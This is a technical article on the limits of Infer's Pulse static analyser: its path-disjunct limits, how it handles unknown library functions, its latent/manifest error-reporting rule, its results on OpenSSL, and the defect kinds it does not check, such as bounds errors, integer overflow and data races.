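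Vanegue and colleagues measured how a higher limit affects running time and alerts in Pulse∞, an extension of Pulse that looks for infinite loops and recursion. On OpenSSL, it raised 12 loop alerts in 86 seconds with a limit of 3, 21 in 97 seconds with a limit of 10, and 27 in 157 seconds with a limit of 20. Going from 3 to 10 therefore took 13% more time and produced 75% more alerts. The extra alerts may include false ones, since only 4 of the original 12 were unintended infinite loops. On their benchmark programs, a limit of 3 found 14 of the 15 bugs that a limit of 20 found. The figures don't show how many more memory errors a higher limit would find.

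### Too many paths

Branches multiply the number of paths, so the analyser keeps only a limited number of disjuncts and drops the rest. The `--pulse-max-disjuncts` option sets the limit. Ko and Oh's *Learning to Boost Disjunctive Static Bug-Finders* gives the default as 20 for Infer 1.0.0. The manual describes the option but doesn't give its default.

Five branches are enough to exceed a limit of 20:

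```c
void pick(int a, int b, int c, int d, int e) {
    int n = 0;
    int *p = NULL;
    if (a) n += 1;
    if (b) n += 2;
    if (c) n += 4;
    if (d) n += 8;
    if (e) n += 16;
    if (n == 0) *p = 42;
}
```

The number of paths doubles at each branch and reaches 32 after the fifth, so the analyser must drop 12 of them. The function crashes on only one path, where all five arguments are zero.

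The order in which the analyser considers paths determines whether it keeps that one. Pulse-X takes the "true" side of each `if` first. With a limit of 20, it would keep the 16 paths where `a` is true, then four where `a` is false but `b` and `c` are true, and would drop the path that crashes.

The loss also affects callers. A function that calls `pick(0, 0, 0, 0, 0)` crashes every time, but the summary of `pick` has no entry for that call. Under the published algorithm, the analyser would stop following the caller's path there and miss any later errors on it too.

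Ko and Oh found a memory leak in BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software. One line calls `sdp_seq_alloc` to allocate a block, and the next calls `sdp_attr_replace` to put the block in a linked list. If `sdp_attr_replace` can't allocate a new list element, it leaves the list unchanged, and the program loses its only pointer to the block. Without a limit, `sdp_seq_alloc` would have more than 1,000 summary entries and `sdp_attr_replace` more than 2,000, which gives over two million combinations. About 7% of the combinations leak memory, but Infer's ordinary search missed the bug.

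Pulse-X similarly missed an error in OpenSSL behind 20 conditional statements and two loops because it reached the disjunct limit first.

A higher limit finds more but quickly becomes expensive. Ko and Oh ran Infer 1.0.0 with only Pulse enabled on 15 C programs, totalling about 3.7 million lines, and got these results:

| Disjunct limit | Alarms | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,160 | 659 |
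| 10 | 1,305 | 1,642 |
| 20 | 1,415 | 5,444 |
| 40 | 1,526 | 21,425 |
| 60 | 1,637 | 39,684 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 60 disjuncts increased the number of alarms by 16% and made the analysis about seven times slower. For the text editor Vim, the time rose from 926 to 7,448 seconds, and the number of alarms stayed at one. A higher limit can also produce fewer alarms. For the database Redis, the number fell from four to two when the limit rose from 20 to 40.

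A better choice of paths helped much more than a higher limit. Version 1.0.0 ordered paths by the syntax of their conditions, so it kept putting off the same branches. Ko and Oh instead trained a classifier on paths from other programs to predict which states would contribute to an alarm. With a limit of five, their version raised 1,668 alarms in 875 seconds. When it could choose among three trained models for each program, it raised 2,740 alarms in 2,443 seconds. That was nearly twice as many alarms as the standard version raised with a limit of 20, in less than half the time.

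These alarms are unconfirmed, and a classifier trained to find alarms may also favour false ones. Still, the result suggests that the default search misses many detectable errors, as it did in BlueZ.

### Other limits and settings

Pulse can also give up on a whole function. The manual lists these limits:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--pulse-max-cfg-size` | Skips a function if its control-flow graph, the map of its possible paths, is too large |
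| `--pulse-max-heap` | Abandons a function if the analysis uses too much memory |
| `--timeout` | Abandons a function after a given number of seconds |
| `--pulse-recency-limit` | Limits how many array elements and structure fields Pulse tracks for each address |

The option `--log-pulse-coverage` records in `stats/stats.txt` where coverage stops. This is useful when a run reports nothing, because the log can show that Pulse skipped part of the code.

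Another setting, `--pulse-unsafe-malloc`, which is off by default, makes Pulse assume that `malloc` never returns null. Turning it on may reduce unwanted reports, but Pulse will then miss every null dereference caused by an allocation failure.

### Functions without code

Infer treats a function as unknown if it doesn't have the function's code. The function may belong to a third-party library, or the program may call it through a function pointer that Pulse can't resolve. According to Infer's page on Pulse, the analyser makes optimistic assumptions about these calls to avoid false positives. It discards what it has established about memory reachable from the call's arguments, then continues.

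The page gives an example of a leak that Pulse misses for this reason. In simplified form, it is:

```c
void unknown(int *p);   /* sets *p to 5 */

void lost_leak(void) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (x != NULL)
        unknown(x);
}
```

The library function `unknown` only writes a number, so the block leaks when `lost_leak` ends. But Infer doesn't have the function's code, so its analysis has to allow for the function freeing the block. Pulse therefore stops treating the block as allocated and reports nothing.

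The same treatment can cause a false alarm:

```c
void false_alarm(int *x) {
    unknown(x);
    if (*x != 5) {
        int *p = NULL;
        *p = 42;
    }
}
```

After the call, `*x` is always 5, so the program never enters the branch. But Pulse has no value for `*x`, so it can follow the branch and report a null dereference.

The original example tests `x != 5`, which compares the pointer rather than the number it points to. This is probably a typo, and it may explain why the sample run on the same page prints "No issues found". With this test, the supposed false alarm depends on the address the caller passes, and Pulse holds back errors that depend on the caller.

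A clean run doesn't mention the skipped call, but the function's summary does. This command prints the summary:

```
infer debug --procedures --procedures-filter 'lost_leak' --procedures-summary
```

The output contains a `skipped_calls` entry for `unknown`. This means that Pulse analysed `lost_leak` without the code of `unknown`, which it calls, not that `lost_leak` has a bug. A clean run with many skipped calls is a weaker reason to accept code than a clean run with none.

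Suppressing every report that involves an unknown function would hide too many real bugs. Le and colleagues considered this for Pulse-X, which gives arbitrary values to an unknown function's result and pointer arguments and assumes the call does nothing else. On OpenSSL 3.0.0, suppression would have removed all the false positives they saw, but also 5 of the 15 bugs that the OpenSSL maintainers confirmed.

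Users can instead describe what an unknown function does. OpenSSL's allocation function, `CRYPTO_malloc`, calls `malloc` through a pointer that the program sets while running, so Le and colleagues configured Pulse-X to treat it as `malloc`. Pulse-X then inferred the behaviour of the other OpenSSL functions built on it. Pulse has similar settings, such as `--pulse-model-malloc-pattern` and `--pulse-model-free-pattern`. A wrong description can hide bugs, for example if a user declares that a function never returns null when it sometimes does.

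### Arithmetic

Pulse-X checks a path's numerical conditions with a prover for rational numbers. Unlike rationals, C integers can't be fractions and have a maximum size. Le and colleagues identify this difference as a possible source of false positives. For example, `2 * x == 1` is true for the rational number ½ but for no C integer. A prover for rationals would accept a path with this condition, so the analyser could report an error that can't occur.

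The difference can also hide an error. If `x` is an `unsigned int` with the largest possible value, `x + 1` wraps around to zero, so `x + 1 < x` is true. No rational number satisfies that condition, so the analyser would discard the path. Programmers use comparisons like this to detect overflow, so a bug in the code that handles the overflow could go unreported.

### Recent attempts to reduce the losses

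Infer 1.3.0 added a way to combine Pulse's usual reasoning with over-approximation. According to Infer's release notes, it can join several descriptions of memory into one that covers them all. This could preserve information about paths that Pulse would otherwise drop at the disjunct limit. But a joined description may include states that no run can reach, so it could also bring back false positives. The feature is off by default, and the manual marks this kind of reasoning as experimental.

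*Inferring Incorrectness Specifications for Object-Oriented Programs*, by Li, Le and colleagues, presents ILoop, a Java analyser that reduces the number of paths by merging compatible summary entries without discarding the information in them. ILoop also handles calls whose target depends on an object's run-time type. In one of Infer's test programs, a class `B` replaces a method of class `A` with a version that returns null. Pulse analysed only the version in `A` and missed the resulting null dereference, but ILoop found it. In tests on real projects, ILoop improved the precision of null-dereference reports by 27% compared with Pulse.

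Pulse can now produce specialised summaries for particular calls, for example when two arguments contain the same address or when an object has a more specific type than its declared one. Version 1.3.0 fixed several problems with this feature, so the current version may be more capable than the one compared with ILoop.

Pulse∞ avoids the loop limit when checking for infinite loops. If a pass through a loop returns to a state with the same relevant conditions, the loop can repeat forever, and Pulse∞ can prove this without following every pass. On about 50 million lines of open-source code, it raised 280 loop alerts, of which 38 were unintended infinite loops and 36 were intended ones. The method doesn't help Pulse find a memory error that occurs after a long but finite loop.

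### What this may mean for AI-written code

None of these studies measured AI-written code separately, so we can only infer how it affects the search. Two common situations seem likely to cause problems.

Pulse might miss bugs in code that relies heavily on libraries. Suppose an agent writes a function that downloads a file, decompresses it and parses the contents, using a different library for each step. If Infer has neither the libraries' code nor built-in descriptions of them, it will treat most of the important calls as unknown. Pulse could still find a mistake in the code between the calls, but it might miss a leak of an object that one library allocated and another should have freed.

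The other is a fragment, such as a single function a model wrote in answer to a question. If the fragment lacks a header or a type definition, it won't compile, and Infer may capture nothing. If it compiles but calls missing helper functions, those functions are unknown. Inventing the missing helpers would let the analysis run, but the result would depend on whether they behave like the real ones.

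A fragment may also have no callers. Pulse can still analyse it and record any errors in its summary, but some of those errors will depend on arguments that only a caller could supply.

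## Which errors Pulse reports and which it holds back

Pulse can prove many errors that aren't worth reporting. Le and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very short function:

```c
void deref(int *x) {
    *x = 10;
}
```

The triple `[x = null] deref(x) [er: x = null]` is true because the function crashes if a caller passes null. But many C functions crash on a bad pointer, and programmers usually rely on callers not to pass one. A tool that reported every such triple would overwhelm its users with warnings about harmless code.

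Pulse therefore needs a rule for choosing which errors to report, and the rule has to work even when the analysed code doesn't include the function's callers.

### Latent and manifest errors

An error is latent if it occurs only when the caller's inputs meet some condition, and manifest if it can occur whatever the context of the call. The null dereference in `deref` is latent, but a function that always runs `deref(NULL)` has a manifest error.

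Pulse keeps latent errors in its function summaries and checks their conditions again at each call. Infer's page on Pulse has an example of this, but the example contains a mistake. It passes a pointer by value, so setting the parameter to null changes only the called function's own copy. This version passes the pointer's address instead:

```c
void clear_if_positive(int n, int **p) {
    if (n > 0)
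        *p = NULL;
}

void latent_error(int n, int *p) {
    clear_if_positive(n, &p);
    *p = 42;
}

void manifest_error(int *p) {
    latent_error(1, p);
}
```

With a valid pointer, `latent_error` crashes only if `n` is positive. Pulse stores the error with that condition and reports nothing. `manifest_error` calls `latent_error` with `n` set to 1, which meets the condition, and no value of its own argument can prevent the crash, so Pulse reports the error there.

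For the formal definition, let ⟦*C*⟧*er* be the set of pairs (*s*, *s′*) such that the code *C*, started in state *s*, can stop with an error in state *s′*. A true triple `[p] C [er: q]` describes a manifest error if

```
for every s there is an s′ such that
(s, s′) ∈ ⟦C⟧er  and  s′ satisfies q ∗ true
```

The `∗ true` allows for any other memory the program has in use. The definition requires only one failing run from each starting state, so a missing null check after `malloc` is a manifest error even if allocation almost never fails in practice. A report from Pulse shows that an error is possible, but not how often it will happen.

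### Four conditions

It might seem enough to check that the presumption of a triple is empty, but this function shows why it isn't:

```c
void seven(int x) {
    int *p = NULL;
    if (x == 7)
        *p = 1;
}
```

The triple `[emp] seven(x) [er: x = 7]` is true although the error needs `x` to be 7, just as the earlier triple for `f(b, x)` stayed true without its condition on `b`. In *Outcome Logic*, Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023) criticise incorrectness logic because a programmer can't tell from the presumption what is sufficient to trigger the bug, so a tool needs a separate check. They propose a different logic whose triples start from every state that satisfies the precondition, and prove that one such triple expresses the whole definition of a manifest error.

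Checking the definition directly would mean considering every possible calling context. Le and colleagues instead proved that four simpler conditions are sufficient. They write the result *q* as `∃X. κ ∧ π`, where *κ* describes the heap, *π* contains the other constraints, such as equalities, and *X* lists the values the formula leaves open ("some address *L*"). The remaining variables in *q*, called *Y*, stand for values the caller may control.

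| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `p ≡ emp ∧ true` | The presumption demands nothing of the caller |
| `sat(q)` | At least one state satisfies the result |
| `locs(κ) ⊆ X` | The result leaves open every heap address it mentions, so it doesn't depend on a particular one |
| `sat(π[v / Y ∪ locs(κ)])` for all `v` | The other conditions can be true whatever the caller's values and whatever addresses `malloc` returns |

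The condition on *π* rules out `seven`. If the caller passes 2, *π* becomes 2 = 7, which is never true.

The condition on heap addresses matters when an error depends on which address `malloc` returns. Suppose a function receives a pointer `x`, calls `malloc`, and crashes if the new block's address equals `x`. ISL allows a proof to assume that `malloc` returns `x`, which makes the error provable. But if the caller's `x` points to a live block, `malloc` can't return that address. The condition excludes the proof's result because it contains `x ↦ _`, which refers to a particular address. Rewriting the result as `∃L. L ↦ _ ∧ L = x` would satisfy this condition but not the one on *π*, since *L* and `x` can differ.

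The function `foo` from the previous section, which stores null in a new block and passes the block to `set`, meets all four conditions. Its triple is

```
[emp]  foo()  [er: ∃L. L ↦ null ∧ L ≠ null]
```

The presumption is empty, a state can satisfy the result, *L* is left open, and every address of a live block differs from null.

The conditions apply to one triple at a time, which has an odd consequence:

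```c
void always(int b) {
    int *p = NULL;
    if (b)
        *p = 1;
    else
        *p = 2;
}
```

This function crashes on every call. But one triple ends with `b` non-zero and the other with `b` equal to zero, so each error depends on the value of `b` the caller passes and counts as latent. An analyser that checks the two triples separately would report nothing until it analysed a call with a known value of `b`.

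### The true positives property

If a function in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the function is dead code or some run of the program from `main` ends in an error. Le and colleagues call this guarantee the true positives property. A complete program has a `main` function and contains the code of every function it calls.

By definition, a manifest error has a failing run from every state. So whatever state the program is in when it reaches a call to the function, at least one run from that state hits the error, and the error ends the program.

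The exception for dead code has to cover functions that no run reaches, for example because the only call is behind a condition that is never true. A function that an agent has just written may also be dead code if nothing calls it yet. A manifest error in such a function can't harm the current program, but it could occur as soon as a run reaches a call to the function, so it is still a good reason to reject the function.

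### Looser rules

The strict definition leaves out some errors that programmers would want to know about:

```c
void h(int *x) {
    free(x);
    *x = 2;
}
```

The triple `[x ↦ _] h(x) [er: x ↛]` requires the caller to supply a live block, so its presumption isn't empty and the error isn't strictly manifest. But callers normally do supply a live block to such a function. Le and colleagues call the error relaxed-manifest. Their looser rule allows live memory in the presumption, but no freed memory or other conditions. It still excludes the triple that starts with `x ↛`, where the caller has already freed the block.

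The published rule leaves the other three conditions unchanged. Taken literally, the condition on heap addresses would exclude `h`, because the result contains the caller's address `x`. Le and colleagues' proofs for a 2021 draft use a version that also permits addresses from the presumption, which fits the example. The true positives theorem covers only strictly manifest errors, although using the looser rule on OpenSSL revealed extra bugs without adding false positives.

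Pulse uses a looser rule too. Infer's *Module Pulselib.PulseFormula* describes it for version 1.2.0 in terms of the path condition, which is everything the path has assumed at `if` statements and loops. An error is manifest if the path condition is empty or contains only harmless facts, such as an allocated pointer being different from null. Infer's *Pulselib.PulseArithmetic* adds a check that also makes an error latent if it requires two of the caller's pointers to be equal. Under these rules, Pulse would hold back the errors in `seven` and `always`.

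The rule has since changed in Infer's development version. According to Infer's *Module Pulselib.PulseFormula*, a test in the function under analysis no longer makes an error latent, and only tests in the functions it calls can do so. The reasoning is that a programmer who writes a test presumably expects both outcomes to occur, whereas a called function may contain defensive tests for situations that never arise in this program.

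Under the newer rule, Pulse would report `seven` and `always` but would still hold back `latent_error`, because the test of `n` is in `clear_if_positive`. The change isn't in Infer's release notes for version 1.3.0, but running Pulse on a function like `seven` would show which rule an installed version uses. That release added an issue type called `COMPARED_TO_NULL_AND_DEREFERENCED`. Judging by its name, it covers pointers that the code both compares with null and dereferences, so it would catch some errors that the older rule holds back.

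### Why leaks are an exception

Pulse-X reports memory leaks even when they are latent. To detect leaks, it keeps a set of allocated blocks. A successful `malloc` adds a block to the set, and `free` removes it. At the end of each function, Pulse-X follows pointers from the variables that remain in use. Any block in the set that it can't reach this way has leaked.

The following leak depends on the caller:

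```c
void log_line(int quiet) {
    char *buf = malloc(100);
    if (quiet)
        return;
    free(buf);
}
```

A caller can avoid the leak by always passing zero, but nobody would call it a mistake to pass 1. Le and colleagues argue that a leak inside a function is very rarely the caller's fault. Leaks are also hard for users to notice and easy for developers to fix, so reporting a doubtful one does little harm.

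Pulse makes the same exception. Infer's *Pulselib.PulseLatentIssue* lists the errors Pulse can hold back, which are accesses to invalid addresses and certain errors in Erlang programs. Infer therefore has issue types such as `USE_AFTER_FREE_LATENT` and `NULLPTR_DEREFERENCE_LATENT`, but none for latent leaks.

Pulse-X also reports every null dereference it finds in `main`, whether latent or manifest.

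The exception for leaks makes a leak report slightly weaker grounds for rejecting code, because the true positives property doesn't apply to latent leaks and the program may never take the leaking path. The code is probably still wrong, but someone should read the path before rejecting an otherwise good change.

### Old bugs in OpenSSL

Le and colleagues tested their rule on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old version, to see which of the reported bugs developers had since fixed. Pulse-X analysed its 8,658 functions in four minutes of processor time. It found 306 issues, reported 26 and held back 280.

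Developers had fixed 19 of the 26, a fix rate of 73%. Of the other seven, three remained in the code and four were in functions that no longer existed. The fix rate differed sharply between the two kinds of bug:

| Kind of bug | Reported | Later fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | 12 | 12 |
| Memory leak | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 19 |

Every null dereference that passed the filter was worth fixing, and the unfixed reports were all leaks, which didn't have to pass it. Twelve is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the filter working as intended.

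Le and colleagues inspected the 280 issues that Pulse-X held back and judged that most would have been false positives. One held-back issue is in `file_ctrl`, which reads a field of its argument `b` without checking whether `b` is null. The function was unchanged in OpenSSL 3.0.0, released years later, presumably because no caller passes null.

Some were real bugs, though. In simplified form, the function `chopup_args` contains this code:

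```c
void chopup_args(ARGS *arg) {
    if (arg->count == 0) {
        arg->count = 20;
        arg->data = malloc(20 * sizeof(char *));
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < arg->count; i++)
        arg->data[i] = NULL;
}
```

If `arg->count` is zero, the function allocates an array. If that allocation fails, `arg->data` is null, and the first pass of the loop writes to it. Pulse-X proved this error but classified it as latent, because it occurs only when the caller passes a structure whose `count` is zero.

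OpenSSL's `main` function sets `arg.count` to zero and later calls `chopup_args`, so Pulse-X should have been able to report the error in `main`. But the call comes after the 20 conditional statements and two loops mentioned earlier, so Pulse-X hit its disjunct limit first. Infer's old engine had reported the bug in 2015, and the developers had fixed it.

Pulse can safely hold back a latent error only if it later examines the call that triggers the error, and its search limits make that less likely in long functions with many branches. Under the development version's rule, Pulse would probably report this error in `chopup_args` itself, because the test of `arg->count` is in the same function.

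### How many bugs did the rule cost?

Le and colleagues also ran the then-current version of Infer on OpenSSL 1.0.1h. It reported 80 issues, of which developers had fixed 39 (49%). Eight of those 39 were among the 19 that Pulse-X reported. Pulse-X classified all 41 unfixed issues as latent.

Pulse-X's reports were therefore more reliable, but Infer found about twice as many bugs that developers fixed. Pulse-X found 19 and Infer 39, including 8 that both found, for a total of 50 distinct fixed bugs. Pulse-X found 38% of these and Infer 78%.

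The 38% is not Pulse-X's recall, because the 50 bugs include only those that at least one of the two tools reported. Counting the bugs that both missed would lower the percentage. The total also leaves out real bugs that nobody fixed, and counting those could raise or lower the percentage. A different second tool would also have produced a different set of bugs.

A smaller comparison gives a lower figure. In 2015, Infer's old engine found 15 bugs in OpenSSL that the developers then fixed. Pulse-X reported four of them, or 27%. It found another five, all null dereferences, but held them back as latent. It missed the other six, which were all leaks. Le and colleagues weren't sure why, though the order in which Pulse-X explores paths may be part of the reason.

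This doesn't measure recall either, because the 15 bugs are those that one tool found and developers considered worth fixing. They are little evidence about bugs the tool couldn't find. The newer version of Infer reported only four of the 15, which suggests that the set reflects the peculiarities of the 2015 version.

Without the reporting rule, Pulse-X would also have reported the five latent bugs, for a total of nine out of 15 instead of four, but its users would have received 280 more reports on this version of OpenSSL. Le and colleagues conclude that the rule could perhaps be loosened, if that doesn't bring back reports of bugs that nobody wants to fix.

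The same choice arises in other tools that analyse functions without their callers. UC-KLEE, a 2015 tool that executes functions symbolically, reported five real leaks in OpenSSL and 267 false ones, plus another 269 false ones in one sub-library. These figures are only roughly comparable with Pulse-X's seven fixed and seven unfixed leaks, because the tools analysed different versions of OpenSSL.

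### New bugs and false alarms

A fix rate on old code depends partly on which bugs other people found, so Le and colleagues also ran Pulse-X on the then-current beta of OpenSSL 3.0.0. The analysis covered 22,979 functions and took 16 minutes of processor time.

Pulse-X reported 30 issues in OpenSSL. The researchers examined them by hand and judged 15 to be real (eight null dereferences and seven leaks), 5 to be uncertain and 10 to be probably false. They submitted patches for the 15 to OpenSSL's maintainers, who agreed that all were genuine bugs. At least half of the reports were therefore correct, or two-thirds if the uncertain ones were all real. The 15 bugs were still there even though Coverity, a commercial analyser, regularly scanned OpenSSL.

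Infer reported 116 issues on the same version, including seven of the 15 confirmed bugs. The researchers noticed more than 40 likely false positives among its reports and didn't examine the rest.

Ten false alarms out of 30 may seem to contradict a theorem called the true positives property. But the theorem is about complete programs, and Pulse-X lacked the code of some library functions that OpenSSL calls. One of the false alarms shows how this matters. In simplified form, the code is:

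```c
int init_data(CTX *ctx) {
    GLOBAL *g = get_global(ctx);
    if (g == NULL) return 0;
    g->lock = new_lock();
    return g->lock != NULL;
}
```

The pointer `g` points to a field inside `ctx`, which exists after the function ends, so the program can still reach the new lock. But `get_global` depends on three threading functions whose code Pulse-X didn't have. Pulse-X gave the result an arbitrary value and lost the connection between `g` and `ctx`. It then treated `g` as pointing to a local block, classified the lock as unreachable at the end of the function, and reported a leak.

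Every false positive that the researchers saw in OpenSSL involved an unknown function, so a report deserves more confidence when the analyser had the code for every function on the reported path. The theorem's assumptions are then closer to being true. If the path goes through a library call, the reviewer should check what that call does.

People can also mistake a real bug for a false positive. When Le and colleagues reported a null dereference in `ssl_excert_prepend`, a maintainer replied that it was a false positive because `app_malloc` stops the program when it runs out of memory. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the path in Pulse-X's report led to the other one, which returned null instead. The maintainer accepted the bug and changed that function to stop the program too, after which Pulse-X no longer reported the error.

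Something similar happened with the leak in `www_body`. A maintainer worried that the proposed patch would free a block twice and suggested a different one, but Pulse-X still found the leak after the maintainer's change. The proposed patch was safe because the library counts references to each block, and the maintainer accepted it. So a developer's first reaction to a report doesn't always show whether the report is true.

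According to Le and colleagues, a slightly relaxed version of the manifest rule reduced false positives enough for Meta to turn on null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines. Developers fixed tens of new bugs during code review, and the fix rate was over 80%. This is the only figure for Pulse itself, as the similar one that Facebook published in 2015 was for Infer's old engine.

The fix rate is a reason to take Pulse's reports seriously, but Le and colleagues don't give the number of reports behind it. The rate also only approximates the share of reports that were true, since developers may change harmless code to silence a warning, or leave a real bug alone because it seems unlikely to matter. It doesn't cover bugs that Pulse held back, because developers never saw them.

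### Functions that have no callers yet

The reporting rule matters most when someone checks a new function, such as a single function generated by a model, before writing the code that calls it. Pulse can report the function's manifest errors and leaks, but it holds back other latent errors because no call exists that could meet their conditions.

Pulse may still catch the error if the function later becomes part of a larger program. Someone who checked only `latent_error` would get no report, but whoever later added `manifest_error`, possibly a different author, would get one if Pulse had kept the relevant path. For a function in a public library, the dangerous call may be in another organisation's code, which the library's own analysis will never include.

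Whether a latent error is a bug at all depends on what the function is supposed to do. Suppose the request was for a function that returns −1 when its argument is null, and the model wrote this:

```c
int first(int *x) {
    return *x;
}
```

For this request, the crash on null is plainly a bug. If the request had said that callers will always pass a valid pointer, the code would be as harmless as `deref`. Pulse has no access to the request, so it treats both cases the same way and reports nothing.

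A reviewer who knows the requirement can supply the missing context with a small caller:

```c
int main(void) {
    return first(NULL);
}
```

The condition for the error is now true, so Pulse should report it. The reviewer doesn't need to run the program or work out an expected result, but does have to decide which arguments the function must accept. An existing test suite would already have recorded some of those decisions.

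## Kinds of defect that Pulse does not look for

Pulse has no check for many kinds of defect, and a longer search will not find them. It also misses some bugs that it can report, such as a use after free behind a long loop, but a higher limit or a small caller can reveal those.

### The current list of issue types

An issue type is Infer's term for a kind of problem it can report. The manual for Infer 1.3.0 lists the issue types and marks which are on by default. Each issue type belongs to a checker, which is one of Infer's separate analyses. Pulse is one checker, and eight others also run by default.

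A report appears only if the checker runs and the issue type is enabled. These settings are independent, so the manual's list of issue types is easy to misread. It marks `BUFFER_OVERRUN_L1` as "enabled by default", but the checker that produces it doesn't run by default. Pulse runs by default, but `MEMORY_LEAK_CPP` is disabled, so a default run can report leaks in C but not in C++. The option `--print-active-checkers` shows which checkers will run.

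With the default settings of version 1.3.0, a clean run means the following:

| Kind of defect | Does Pulse check it? | Does another Infer checker? | What a clean run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference, use after free | Yes | No | Weak evidence that there is none |
| Memory leak | Yes, but off for C++ | No | Weak evidence for C, nothing for C++ |
| Out-of-bounds access | No | `bufferoverrun`, off | Nothing |
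| Integer overflow | No | `bufferoverrun`, off | Nothing |
| Division by zero | No | No | Nothing |
| Data race | No | `racerd`, on | Weak evidence for some Java, C++ and Objective-C classes |
| Infinite loop or recursion | Yes, but off | No | Nothing |
| Injection | Only between configured sources and sinks | No | Nothing without configuration |
| Missing authorisation | No | `topl`, off, if the user writes a rule | Nothing |
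| Wrong result | Only if an assertion defines the right one, and off | No | Nothing |

Pulse can also report some problems outside the table, such as a variable the program reads before giving it a value, a file the program never closes, and C++ code that copies an object needlessly.

Upgrading Infer can remove some issue types. Infer's *List of all issue types* for version 1.2.0 attributes division by zero and access to an empty C++ vector to the old engine, Biabduction. Version 1.3.0 no longer includes that engine, so its manual lists neither issue type.

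### Out-of-bounds access

Pulse checks whether memory is allocated and still valid, but it has no issue type for out-of-bounds accesses. Infer's *List of all categories of issue types* has 15 entries under "Memory error", and none is for out-of-bounds accesses.

The following function is supposed to make a string of `n` spaces:

```c
char *blank(int n) {
    char *s = malloc(n);
    if (s == NULL) return NULL;
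    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s[i] = ' ';
    s[n] = '\0';
    return s;
}
```

A C string ends with a zero byte, so a string of eight spaces needs nine bytes. The function requests eight, numbered 0 to 7, and then writes the zero to byte 8. This off-by-one write happens on every call in which the allocation succeeds.

Pulse reports nothing here. The function checks for null, writes through a pointer to a live block, and returns the block to its caller, so there is no null dereference, use after free or leak. An ordinary test might also pass, because allocators often supply slightly more memory than the program requested.

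Infer's `bufferoverrun` checker, also called Inferbo, can find this kind of error. It tracks the lowest and highest values each number may have, and compares the interval for an array's size with the interval for the position the program accesses. In `blank`, both intervals are [*n*, *n*]. Positions start at zero, so an array of size *n* has no position *n*.

Intervals over-approximate. If a variable is either 0 or 10, its interval is [0, 10], which also contains 5. The checker can therefore warn about an access that never happens, and it grades each report by how likely it is to be true:

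| Grade | When the checker uses it | Example size | Example position | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The access must be out of bounds | [3, 3] | [5, 5] | On |
| L2 | The access may be out of bounds | [3, 3] | [0, 5] | On |
| L3 | No other grade fits | | | On |
| L4 | One end of an interval is infinite | [3, 3] | [0, +∞] | Off |
| L5 | Nothing is known about a value | [3, 3] | [−∞, +∞] | Off |
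| S2 | The access is unsafe for symbolic values | [*n*, *n*] | [*n*, +∞] | On |
| U5 | The access depends on an unknown value | | | Off |

The write in `blank` fits S2. The loop in the first section writes to `a[0]` through `a[4]` in a four-element array. It fits L2 because most of those positions are safe.

An L1 report is a good reason to reject code if the program can reach the line. An L2 report needs a closer look. U5 reports are off by default and usually involve unknown functions, so the default settings may hide an overrun when the index comes from a file or network message through a library call. Turning on U5 would show these reports, but probably also many false ones.

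A clean run of `bufferoverrun` does not prove that the code has no buffer overruns either, although interval analysis can in principle cover every execution. Facebook Research's *Inferbo* explains that the developers tuned the checker to find some common overruns in Facebook's code. The checker can also skip large functions.

Adding `--bufferoverrun` to the command runs the buffer overrun checker alongside the default checkers. Infer's page on the checker marks it as deprecated and says "Use Pulse instead", and Infer's release notes say a future version may remove it. The 1.3.0 manual lists no Pulse issue type that could replace it, so anyone who follows that advice today loses Infer's only check for array bounds.

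Bounds errors are among the most serious software defects. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, has a yearly Top 25 of the weaknesses that attackers exploit. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) announced the 2025 edition on 11 December 2025, and CWE's *News & Events* (2026) mentions no newer one up to the end of October. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that out-of-bounds write ranks fifth, down two places. CyberMaterial's *MITRE Lists Top 25 Software Vulnerabilities* reports that out-of-bounds read and use after free are also in the top ten.

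A default run of Pulse looks for only one of those ten weaknesses, use after free. The ranking isn't specific to AI-written code, so it doesn't show how common each weakness is in that code.

### Integer overflow

An integer overflow occurs when a calculation gives a number too large or too small for its type. It often leads to a bounds error:

```c
unsigned int count = 536870913;
long long *a = malloc(count * 8);
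```

The program needs room for about 537 million eight-byte elements. On a typical machine, `count * 8` wraps around at 2³² and gives 8, so `malloc` returns a block that holds only one element. Any write past that element is out of bounds.

Pulse has no issue type for integer overflow. The `bufferoverrun` checker does, and it uses similar grades. Adding 1 to the largest `int` produces an L1 report because the addition must overflow. If the number added could be 0 or 1, the report is L2 because the addition may not overflow. The checker can also warn about a `malloc` call whose size is negative, zero, or at least a million.

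### Data races

A data race occurs when two threads can access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no common lock keeps them apart. This Java class has one:

```java
@ThreadSafe
public class Counter {
    private int n;
    public synchronized int get() { return n; }
    public void add() { n = n + 1; }
}
```

The `synchronized` keyword makes `get` hold the object's lock while it reads `n`, but `add` changes `n` without the lock. Two threads that call `add` at the same time may both read 5 and both write 6, so one of the additions is lost.

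Infer looks for races with RacerD, a separate checker. RacerD records which memory each method reads or writes and which locks protect each access, then looks for conflicting pairs. It doesn't try out the possible orderings of two threads, according to Facebook's *Open-sourcing RacerD*. In `Counter`, the unlocked write in `add` conflicts with the read in `get`.

RacerD needs some sign that a class is meant for several threads. In Java, the sign is a lock or an annotation such as `@ThreadSafe`, though the option `--racerd-always-report-java` makes RacerD treat every class as annotated. In C++ and Objective-C, RacerD reports inconsistent locking only when a class uses locks directly and has one public method that writes a value under a lock and another that reads it without one. This rule would therefore miss races in code where an agent left out locks altogether. It also doesn't apply to plain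 C, which has no classes.

RacerD is neither sound for proving nor sound for reporting. Its developers designed it to produce few false positives, and it did so well in practice that Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, looked for a mathematical explanation. They proved that an idealised version reports only real races, under assumptions that include these:

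- Any `if` statement or loop can go either way, whatever its condition.
- The program has no recursion. Code after an endless recursion never runs, so a race there would be a false positive, but the fault would lie in missing the recursion rather than in judging the race.
- Any two public methods of the same object can run at the same time.
- Two parameters of the same type can refer to the same object.

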